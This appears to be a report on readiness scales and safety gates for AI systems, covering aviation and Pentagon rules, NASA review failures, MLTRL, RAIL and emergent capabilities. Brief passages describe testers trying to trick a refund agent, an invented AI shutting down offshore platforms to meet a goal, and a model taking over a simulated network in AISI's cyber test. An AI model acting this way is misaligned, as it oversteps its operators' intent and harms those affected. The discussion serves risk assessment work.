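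With machine learning, the tests no longer provide the confidence they should. The program that runs a neural network may have few branches, so a single test image can execute nearly every line. Full code coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network will treat the next image. Developers also can't trace each learned number back to a requirement, the way they can with ordinary code.

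The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on a substitute. Its concept paper of March 2024 sets out "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, control the training, and test the trained model. They then repeat the verification on the version installed in the aircraft, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its outputs. As in the Pentagon's standard, the objectives depend on both the severity of a failure and how much control the AI has. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it works with a person as part of a team, and at level 3 it acts with considerable autonomy.

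The paper covered only levels 1 and 2, and it expected limits on machine learning in software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA did not yet have methods that could produce the required evidence. In November 2025 EASA made its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, again for levels 1 and 2. A scheme for frontier models needs a similar rule for when the required evidence does not exist, because otherwise developers will tend to submit whatever evidence they can produce.

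### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already ties the approval of some AI-enabled weapons to stages of development. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding (putting it into operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

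| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over force | The design allows for it | Demonstrations, with the actual controls and training, have shown it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | The protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in use |
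| Correction | No separate requirement | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary review | Full review |

The two columns are a good model for anyone writing criteria for an AI developer. A promise is enough at the first review, but the second requires a result on nearly the same subject. The directive is less specific about severity. Testing must be "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended attack, but the directive has no scale of consequences, so the officials have to decide what counts as consistent. It separately requires designers to follow MIL-STD-882E.

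Formal development begins at Milestone B for a major program and, for others, after the preliminary design review that ends the work on reducing technical risk. A fast software project may have neither event, which leaves the date of the first review unclear. Fielding is harder to avoid as a trigger for review, because its definition includes prototypes in operational use and applies however the military bought the weapon. An approved weapon also needs new reviews if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval.

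The directive has wide exemptions. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or mines. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones by attacking objects such as missiles are also exempt from the review, as are autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

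Software that recommends targets shows the problem with these distinctions. If an operator approves each target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, even if the operator has only seconds to decide and nearly always agrees. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that officials still read the definition as being about drones and munitions, and proposes extending it to the software that directs them.

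Outsiders can't easily tell how well the reviews work. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials apply the directive, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the revision took effect, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons were subject to review. The secrecy may be justified, but outsiders can't learn whether officials have ever refused a weapon.

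The rule is also due to change. It was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The revision was due by 3 September, and Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week that the deadline was approaching. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rule in December 2026.

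*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defence bill a Senate committee approved in June would write the review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

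### Reviews that approved a disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals in a booster joint failed in the cold. NASA had placed the joint in its highest criticality class, meaning its failure could destroy the shuttle. After seals eroded on earlier flights, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, but the booster manager waived the constraint for one flight after another.

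The night before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, showed NASA managers their evidence of seal damage. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers discounted the link with temperature because damage had also occurred on a warm day. The discussion concentrated on flights with damage, but when the presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights, it found damage on three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above and on all four launched below 65°F. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the dispute. NASA redesigned the joint, set up a safety office at headquarters and did not fly again for 32 months.

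In Columbia's case, NASA had treated a known hazard as normal. Insulating foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights, although the design requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster. Reviewers at the readiness review for the next mission heard about the strike and accepted an argument that the shuttle was safe to fly, largely because earlier flights had survived. On the mission after that, in January 2003, foam hit Columbia's wing during launch.

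Engineers then used a computer model to estimate the damage, but the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The accident investigation board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

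NASA removed the foam ramp that had caused the damage, added inspections in orbit and prepared rescue plans. But another large piece of foam came off on the next flight, in July 2005, and NASA stopped launches again for almost a year. The board also found that the safety organisation still depended on the shuttle program for money, 17 years after Challenger, and called for an engineering authority with separate funding. That recommendation strongly influenced NASA's current practice of funding some engineers outside the project under review.

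Boeing's Starliner capsule was nearly a third case in 2024. Its first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had two software coding errors and lost communications, and NASA and Boeing's joint review also found organisational problems at Boeing. Several thrusters failed on the second uncrewed flight, in 2022. Before the crewed flight, the reviewers knew about those failures and about a helium leak in the propulsion system. They judged that the capsule could cope even if the leak became much worse, and approved the launch.

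More leaks appeared after launch on 5 June 2024, and five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station. The reviewers had relied on spare thrusters, but the spares had the same design and sat in the same hot housings, so one cause could disable several at once. The crew docked safely. After tests on the ground, NASA brought the capsule home without the crew. The flight, planned for eight to 14 days, lasted 93, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner*, and the two astronauts returned in another spacecraft after nine months in space.

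NASA's investigators completed their report on Boeing's Starliner test flight in November 2025, and the agency published it in February 2026. NASA retroactively classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its highest severity level (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership rather than hardware (Scientific American). The report also identified weaknesses in NASA's oversight model (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*). The severity rating came 20 months after the launch, too late to affect how much evidence NASA required during the flight.

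Boeing says it has made substantial progress on the technical problems and changed its culture, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*. But engineers were still looking for the root cause when the report came out. NASA had already decided that the next Starliner would carry only cargo, so Boeing could test its changes in space without risking a crew.

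## Choosing a readiness scale for machine learning

A machine learning system gets most of its behaviour from data, and it can get worse when the data it receives in use change, even if nobody touches the code. NASA's nine readiness levels don't mention data. Several groups have therefore written readiness scales for machine learning, and a designer who wants to tie safety checks to maturity could start from one of those.

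The most detailed scale is the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, or MLTRL. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, by Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, presented it as a preprint in 2021 and was published in *Nature Communications* in 2022. Lavin and colleagues work at organisations including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, MIT, Nvidia and Spotify. They took the idea of levels and gates from spaceflight, but considered NASA's full process "overkill" for most machine learning.

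### The ten levels of MLTRL

MLTRL runs from 0 to 9, and each level ends in a gated review. The reviewers either pass the technology to the next level or list the tasks that remain.

| Level | Work | Data | Reviewers | Safety or ethics check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics, ideas | None needed | The head of the lab or team | None specific to this level |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on how a model behaves | A sample, real or synthetic | Members of the research team | None specific to this level |
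| 2. Proof of principle | Tests in simulated conditions; written research requirements | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Not specified | None specific, but results must be reproducible |
| 3. System development | Cleaner code that other engineers can build on | As at level 2, with some set aside for tests | Engineers and applied AI staff join | Data rules for the field, such as those in healthcare |
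| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstration in a real application | Real and representative | Researchers, engineers, experts in the field, product managers | Possible harm and discrimination; privacy and security |
| 5. Capability | Handover from research to product development | As at level 4, with more people using it | Not specified, but stakeholders must agree | Completion of all the tests planned at level 2 |
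| 6. Application development | Product-quality code | Deliberately difficult inputs; data from new sources | Not specified | Regulatory compliance; a second look at ethics |
| 7. Integration | Connection to existing production systems | A fixed test set for comparing versions | Not specified, but quality assurance staff oversee the data | Ethics again; tests of critical scenarios |
| 8. Mission-ready | Trials of the finished system | Automatic logs of data and performance | Representatives of all stakeholders | Every requirement, then a decision on whether to deploy |
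| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | Live data, monitored for changes | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals | Whether to send the system back to an earlier level |

The standard of work rises with the level. At level 1, Lavin and colleagues discourage full testing of the code because the aim is to experiment quickly, though researchers should still keep the code organised. From level 4 onwards, simulated data are no longer enough. This is roughly the machine learning equivalent of requiring a relevant environment. At level 8, the team may run the model in "shadow mode", where it receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs.

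Few projects start at level 0. A team that takes an existing image recognition model could start at level 3, but it must not skip any level after that. According to Lavin and colleagues, companies usually take a trained model, adjust it with their own data and deploy it, which skips levels 5 to 7.

### Cards, weakest parts and switchbacks

Each technology has a TRL Card, a document that the team updates at every level. It records project information, such as the owners, the reviewers and the versions of the code, model and data. It also records knowledge that developers tend to keep to themselves, such as their assumptions and the cases in which the model fails.

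Lavin and colleagues give a sample card for a level 4 system that helps specialists find cancer in images of brain tissue. The card reports an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. It also records the assumption that images in use will come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and warns that changing the source means retraining the whole model. A hospital with a different scanner would learn from the card that the 97% may not apply to it. The card also gives versions, so a reviewer can see which snapshot of a model the results belong to.

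MLTRL rates a system with several parts at the level of its least ready part. That is only an upper limit, because the parts can still fail in combination. In one of the paper's examples, a recycling app uses a model to recognise an item of rubbish, and the user then adds information. If the model gets slightly worse, the user's input may hide the problem until an unusual image arrives and the whole app fails. MLTRL leaves most such problems to the tests at level 7.

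A switchback is a planned return to an earlier level. It differs from ordinary repetition because the part loses its level and has to pass the later reviews again. Developers sometimes start one, for example when they find a technical gap while joining parts together. Reviewers can also order one at a gate, often because of business needs or timing. Others are "embedded", meaning the process requires them in advance. Under the strictest of these, a deployed system must go back to level 7 or earlier if a team changes any of its components.

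This rule suits AI products better than NASA's practice of assigning a new level to a major upgrade, because small changes can also alter a model's behaviour. But a team that updates its product every week would need 156 reviews a year, three for each update, if it followed the rule literally. The team would probably automate most of the reviews or decide that small changes don't count, and the rule doesn't define how small a change can be and still require reviews.

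Returning a changed system to level 7 may also not go back far enough. The main discussion of harm is at level 4 and the compliance review is at level 6, so a team could add a risky new function and return to level 7 without repeating either. A safety scheme could instead send the system back to whichever earlier check the change might have invalidated. A faster server might require a return only to level 7, a launch in another country to level 6, and a new source of data to level 4.

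Companies that build on other people's models face a further difficulty. Lavin and colleagues warn against sending a project back to a level that the team never carried out, because the team may lack the skills or equipment. A company that starts at level 4 with a bought-in model can't redo the basic research if the model turns out to be faulty, so it has to restrict the model's use, change suppliers or persuade the supplier to fix it.

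### A meteor detector

One of the paper's examples is CAMS, a NASA project that has recorded meteors with hundreds of security cameras since 2010. Scientists originally collected the hard disks and sorted the streaks of light by hand. In 2017 a team at the Frontier Development Lab, a research program that works with NASA, set out to automate the sorting.

At level 1, the team studied what else the cameras recorded, including satellites, plane lights and the eyes of cats looking into the lens. It built a rough version of the whole system at levels 2 and 3. At level 4, a panel of machine learning researchers, engineers, scientists and product managers pressed the team to compare its model with existing methods and helped it deal with an imbalance in the data. At level 5, a public website let people check the model's detections.

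At level 8 the team tried learning from the large store of unlabelled recordings. The method looked promising, but the team sent it back to level 7 for the next version so that it would not delay the rest of the project. The system still needs monitoring in operation because conditions vary by location. In Australia and New Zealand, for example, it can mistake fireflies for meteors.

The camera network has grown sixfold and discovered ten new meteor showers. Lavin and colleagues credit MLTRL with part of the project's success, and say that without the mixed panel the team would probably have overlooked some of its solutions to the data problem. That is plausible, but they are describing projects from their own circle, and one of them, James Parr, belongs to the lab that ran this one. They do not compare it with a similar project that didn't use MLTRL. The work also began three years before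 Lavin and Gregory Renard published the first version of the scale, so the team may have assigned some of the levels in hindsight. The example is reasonable evidence that people can work with MLTRL, but weak evidence that it improves the results. Because missing a meteor doesn't harm anyone, the example isn't evidence about preventing serious harm.

### Where MLTRL puts its safety checks

At level 0 the only reviewer is the person leading the research, who checks whether the mathematics is valid and the idea is new or useful. Every review is also supposed to include an ethics checklist written by the organisation, but at this level the person filling it in has an interest in the project going ahead.

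Lavin and colleagues first expect every organisation to discuss ethics, including possible harm from the model, at level 4, because the system's capabilities and data are known by then. Compliance with regulations becomes mandatory at level 6. The level 7 review should emphasise ethics again, because problems are easier to deal with then than just before release.

This order makes sense for a meteor detector, which can hardly hurt anyone until somebody relies on it. The reviews come too late for a frontier model, which may have dangerous abilities, and may already be in use on company systems, while it is still a research project at level 2 or 3. MLTRL recognises internal use as a type of deployment, but it does not require the team to plan for it until level 6 and has no separate gate for it. A frontier developer who adopted MLTRL would have to move the discussion of harm and the security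 review ahead of the first internal use.

MLTRL is also weak on how much evidence to demand. For each requirement, the team calculates:

risk = probability of failure × value

Here "value" is a whole number from 1 to 10 that rates the component's importance. A component of value 10 that fails 1% of the time has the same risk, 0.1, as a component of value 1 that fails 10% of the time. This scoring may be good enough for deciding what to fix first, but a death is far more than ten times worse than a wrong film recommendation, and a component's importance is not the same as hazard severity. The Pentagon's safety standard rates every catastrophic hazard medium or higher unless designers have eliminated it, and MLTRL has no such minimum. Lavin and colleagues compare the framework to a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot.

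### Breadth, data and trust

Other researchers have focused on factors that a single maturity scale leaves out. *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), written for the European Commission, plotted readiness against generality, the range of tasks a technology covers. In the journal version, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that narrow technologies could reach high readiness levels but more general capabilities could not yet do so.

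That conclusion is out of date, because general-purpose models have since become everyday products. The chart is still useful because a readiness level means little without the range of tasks it covers. For example, a single model might be at level 9 for reading electricity meters from photographs, level 7 for answering questions about bills and level 4 for advising customers in debt. Its maker could truthfully advertise level 9, and a careless buyer might assume it applies to all three tasks.

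In 2019, Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer proposed a way to assess data readiness, which *RAIL* summarises. They replaced the manufacturing criteria in an existing assessment tool with six fields: whether the team has specified the task, whether the data exist, whether the data are in a suitable format and of adequate quality, whether using them is legal, whether the team has captured the expert knowledge it needs, and how mature the algorithm is. Overall readiness is the lowest of the six ratings. MLTRL's reviews cover most of these points, but under the 2019 proposal a legal problem with the data directly lowers the overall rating, however well the model performs.

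Browne, a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, are more concerned with whether commanders can trust a system. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, describe five criteria that a military AI system should satisfy in addition to the usual stages:

| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Example of evidence |
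|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system stay within its commanders' goals, the law and its orders? | Attempts by testers to make it break a rule |
| Justified confidence | Do tests give good reason to rely on it? | Error rates in many conditions, including hostile ones |
| Governance | Can the organisation control it throughout its life? | Named people in charge, records of versions, a way to switch it off |
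| Data readiness | Do the data cover the conditions it will meet? | Winter images for a drone that will fly in winter |
| Human readiness | Can its users work with it and recognise its mistakes? | Exercises in which operators use it correctly |

These criteria address safety more directly than anything in MLTRL. A low score for alignment or confidence should stop deployment until the developers have fixed the problem. But in an emergency, the military could deploy a system that only partly meets one of the criteria, if it knows about the shortfall and takes steps to reduce the risk. Browne and Bailey want an independent team to do the assessment. They also suggest that the Pentagon could require an "AI safety case" before deployment.

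Browne and Bailey accept that nobody can completely assure alignment, and they expect assessors to set the pass thresholds, for instance that extensive testing has found no violation of certain constraints. Human readiness is also hard to establish early, because operators need a nearly finished system to train on. Browne and Bailey wrote the criteria for narrow systems under human supervision, such as target recognition or route planning, and explicitly excluded artificial general intelligence.

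The evidence for the framework is thin. In an earlier version, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) turned the five criteria into an AI Readiness Level (AIRL). *RAIL* reports that they drew on interviews with defence experts, who considered the ordinary TRL ineffective for AI, and that commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as AIRL 1 in the case studies. The abstract by Browne and colleagues describes these systems as hypothetical, so the scores illustrate how the scale works but can't show how often mature AI systems fall short.

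### Caps applied by language models

The newest of these proposals, *RAIL*, dates from August 2026. Its developers, at Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute, combined MLTRL, the European adaptation of TRLs and the six data-related fields into one nine-level scale. They also call this scale AIRL, but it is different from the military one. RAIL is a program that uses language models to rate a project on the scale, based on a written description of the project.

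The rating starts with the most realistic setting in which the system has worked. A test on public benchmarks supports level 3, validation on real data level 5, and a pilot in real use level 7. Level 9 requires sustained operation, monitoring and maintenance. A ready-made model's level doesn't carry over to a new project that uses it.

The program then applies caps, which are upper limits on the rating. A stated weakness in one of the six fields limits the project to level 6 or level 4, depending on how serious it is. If nobody has settled whether the use of the data is legal, for example, the limit is 4. A system in a regulated field can't go above 7 without certification. The result is:

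level = min(evidence level, six field caps, regulatory cap)

One copy of the language model judges the evidence, and six others each look for weaknesses in a single field without seeing one another's answers. They must support each cap on the level with a quotation from the description. Ordinary code then takes the minimum, and a final copy of the model reviews the result. This last copy can lower the level but not raise it, so a persuasive description can't reverse a cap once applied.

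The developers tested the program on ten master's and doctoral theses, using four combinations of scale and method:

| Scale | Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's TRLs | One model, one judgement | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| European adaptation for AI | One model, one judgement | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified scale | One model, one judgement | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Unified scale | Panel of models with caps | 4.5 | 3–5 |

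With the European adaptation, the model placed six of the ten theses at level 7, as if they were prototypes in real use. One of them had only reconstructed a single object with a real camera, and the model's assessment included this limitation but still gave a 7. With the unified scale, the panel lowered two of the single model's ratings and raised none. In a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the panel member responsible for data quality found a statement that the validation data were unbalanced, and the rating fell from 5 to 4.

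No experts had rated the theses, so the test can't show which ratings were correct. It was also small, with ten theses from one institution and one language model. The more cautious ratings look more believable, since few theses end in a working product, but a program that gave every thesis a 4 would also look cautious. The result does support a modest recommendation that human panels look for known weaknesses separately from judging the achievements. When one judge does both at once, an impressive demonstration can outweigh a problem the judge has noticed.

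Two of RAIL's defaults would be dangerous at a safety gate. The program applies a cap only if the description mentions a weakness, so a team that says nothing about its data can score higher than one that admits a problem. And if a panel member returns an unreadable answer, the program assumes there is no cap. These defaults are defensible for sorting many documents, where the developers wanted to avoid invented faults. At a gate, missing evidence or a failed check should hold the project until someone has investigated.

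Human reviewers can be more careful when information is missing. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review of medical studies, two people separately rated each study on a version of the TRL scale for machine learning. When a study gave too little information to choose between neighbouring levels, they assigned the lower one.

### A company rule tied to readiness levels

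Equinor, a Norwegian energy company, sets minimum governance requirements for its machine learning applications at each TRL, according to *AI Governance*, a page for the company's developers. The page refers developers elsewhere for the requirements, so it is a precedent for tying requirements to TRLs but doesn't give other companies a set they could copy.

*AI, HF and TQ* (Ringstad, 2024), a set of slides by a human factors adviser at Equinor, gives a better idea of how the company qualifies new technology. It shows a development process with four numbered gates and marks TRL 4 and TRL 7 along it. The team should write down its acceptance criteria, test the technology as close to real operating conditions as possible, and compare the results with the criteria. An AI system for a control room, for example, would have to use a reliable model of the plant and improve the operators' decisions.

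Ringstad also explains that this is hard with AI because the technology changes quickly while qualification is slow, and because developers often understand too little about its users. In one of the slides' invented examples, an operator asks a general AI to help reduce Equinor's carbon footprint, and it shuts down all the offshore platforms. The AI has done what the operator asked, so it would pass a test of task completion alone.

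Equinor has more than 150 AI tools in its register, according to *on human terms*, a feature from Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator. With that many tools, fixed requirements for each technology readiness level (TRL) save a lot of negotiation. But a translation tool and a control room assistant can be at the same level, so requirements based only on the TRL would ignore the difference in hazard. *Adapting the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Framework to Automated Vehicle Development* (2025) proposes a way around this for self-driving vehicles. It joins the readiness levels to a safety case framework, so that the stage of development and the argument for safety are assessed together.

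### One customer service agent on three scales

Suppose an electricity supplier builds a customer service agent on a frontier model that millions of people already use. The agent can look up accounts, change tariffs and pay refunds of up to £200, using tools that the supplier's engineers finished last month. The team adjusted the agent using records of past customer conversations. It then completed its planned tests in a realistic copy of the billing system, where employees posed as customers and some tried to trick the agent into paying them. Product managers have seen the results and drafted requirements for the finished product. According to the project file, the lawyers have not yet decided whether the supplier may use the conversations this way.

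A salesperson might claim level 9 because the underlying model is in use all over the world. None of the three scales supports that:

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's TRLs | 6 | A prototype of the whole agent has worked in a relevant environment |
| MLTRL | 5 | The agent is passing from research to product development |
| RAIL's unified scale | 4 | The evidence supports level 6, but the unsettled data rights cap it at 4 |

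RAIL's developers match level 5 on the MLTRL scale to level 6 on their own. The numbers differ only because MLTRL starts at 0. A contract that requires "level 6" therefore has to name the scale, or the two sides may expect different amounts of work.

The 4 reflects a difference between the scales in when the legal question matters. NASA's levels don't cover it. Under MLTRL, the reviewers should already have raised privacy and data availability at level 4, and a strict panel might have held the agent there. But compliance becomes mandatory only at level 6, so a more lenient panel could let the team continue while the lawyers work. On the unified scale, testing can't make up for the unresolved legal question.

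The three scores also change for different reasons. If the lawyers approve the use of the conversations, the unified score rises to 6 and the other two stay the same. If the team runs a successful pilot with real customers before the lawyers decide, the agent reaches TRL 7 but stays at 4 on the unified scale. If someone deletes the note about data rights from the project file, the agent would score 6 on RAIL, although its legal position hasn't changed.

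Browne and Bailey's five criteria would not produce a number without pass marks, but they would cover questions that the three scores leave out: whether anyone has counted how often the agent breaks the refund policy, whether the old conversations include enough customers who are in debt or distress, and whether the staff can recognise a bad decision and reverse it. The supplier could sensibly use MLTRL for the stages, answer each of these questions separately, and set a rule that the project stops if any of them is unanswered.

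Even that combination needs a separate rating for hazard. Suppose the engineers later add a tool that lets the agent disconnect a home's electricity. The agent's readiness would fall until they had tested the new version, then return to its previous level. But a wrong decision could now cut off power to someone who depends on a ventilator, whereas before, the worst the agent could do with its tools was lose money or put a customer on the wrong tariff.

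## When capabilities appear suddenly

The electricity supplier's engineers knew they were giving their agent the power to disconnect homes, so they could rate the new hazard before enabling that power. Readiness scales depend on that kind of knowledge, because the people who devised them assumed that engineers develop a technology step by step towards a known function. At TRL 3, for example, a team has to prove the critical function in a laboratory, which requires agreement on what that function is. A reviewer can then treat a low level as a sign that the technology can't yet do much. A cooler at TRL 5 may fail to cool, but it won't unexpectedly gain an unrelated ability, such as flying the drone.

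General-purpose models can develop abilities that nobody specified. This can happen during pretraining or post-training, or after release, when someone connects the model to a new tool. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate such models. Those standards start from a system's intended use.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes the claim that an ability improves sharply as developers scale up a model from the claim that a model can do something nobody trained it to do. Abilities nobody trained for can develop gradually, but they still make it hard to write a list of tests. When an ability appears suddenly, it is hard to decide when to run the tests.

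### The debate about emergent abilities

The argument about sudden abilities goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts that on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved quickly. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might appear just as abruptly.

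In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If only a perfect answer counts, a sum with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense, so a model can improve for a long time while its score stays at zero. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the curves became smooth when Schaeffer's team used measures that gave partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct piece of the answer.

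Newer experiments suggest that scoring explains only some of the jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. At some sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some runs acquiring the ability and others not. The odds of acquiring it changed gradually with size, but anyone who trained a single model at each size could see a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern even with continuous measures.

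*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined individual training runs of Pythia, a family of small open models with snapshots saved throughout training. It covered ten runs at each of five model sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In each successful run examined, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring snapshots. The timing varied from run to run, though larger models made the jump earlier on average and some of the smallest never did. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier words to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into the snapshot from just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

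Abrupt change within a training run does happen, at least for simple skills in models thousands of times smaller than today's. A broad benchmark averages over many such skills, which may be why its overall score often rises smoothly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding by Owen that fits this explanation. Researchers could predict average performance across a large set of tasks from the scale of training, but not performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for safety reviewers, who are often interested in an individual task.

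### How a smooth trend can surprise a reviewer

Even if every underlying skill improves smoothly, success at a long task can arrive quickly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. Then:

chance of completing the task = *p*⁵⁰

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task about 61% of the time. The table shows a series of models, each with half the error rate of the one before.

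| Model | Success per step | Success on the whole task | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Second | 95% | 7.7% | 45% |
| Third | 97.5% | 28% | 4% |
| Fourth | 98.75% | 53% | Below 0.1% |

The success rate per step rises steadily. But a reviewer who gives each model ten attempts at the whole task will probably see no successes from the first model and may well see none from the second. The third will succeed about three times. More attempts would reveal the trend sooner but can be expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt at a realistic hacking exercise costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model.

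The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is only partly reassuring. A better measure can show that progress was smooth all along, but the reviewer still has to worry about whether a model can complete the whole task, because an attacker who gets all but one step right may still be locked out of the network.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen something similar in its own tests. It built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts.

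The formula simplifies real tasks, where some steps are harder than others and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 would imply about two full completions in ten attempts, but Opus 4.6 had none. That may be bad luck, or a few difficult steps may have stopped it. If difficult steps were the cause, a reviewer who watches the average can still be surprised when a new model gets past them.

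### Forecasting the jumps

A forecast is most useful while models still fail the task, which is also when their scores contain the least information. van Adrichem and colleagues, a team at Stanford, get around this by giving the models hints. They might show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model influences each word of the answer. Small models that score almost nothing without help begin to succeed as the hints increase, and their accuracy rises smoothly. More help turns out to have much the same effect as more training, so the team fits both with one curve:

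accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

Here *C* is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *F* is a floor for models that can hardly do the task, and *L* and *A* set the bottom and top of the S. The researchers estimate these values and the three β terms from small models at many levels of help. They then forecast a large model's unaided score by entering its value of *C* and setting *H* to zero.

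In one test, the team forecast a large model's score on school mathematics problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests of mathematics and general knowledge, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard method can also raise false alarms. In one model family, it used two small models to predict a score of almost 100% for a model that scored 12%.

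These are good results, but a safety team could not yet rely on them. The main method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, and it has not been tried on safety tests or long tasks with tools. Only one of the five model families was built as a series for studying scale. The results also depend a good deal on chance. The average error in that series rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when most model sizes had only one training run.

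Other forecasts don't reach as far ahead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes one method to Snell and colleagues, who train small models further on the task itself so that the jump in ability comes earlier. From the results, they can predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation will have the ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using simpler "proxy" tasks on which early performance correlates with later success at harder ones.

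A forecaster can also look for an early sign inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings and different random seeds. Before learning to continue repeated patterns, every model formed an internal component that attends to the previous word. The component's timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability, with a median warning of about 15% of the training run. But when Howe used a language in which the component was useful for something else, it formed in all ten models that had no way of acquiring the ability. A stricter rule that combined several signs removed the false alarms. Nobody has an equivalent sign for the ability to plan a cyberattack, and Howe limits the claim to small models and abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand.

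### The leap in Claude Mythos Preview

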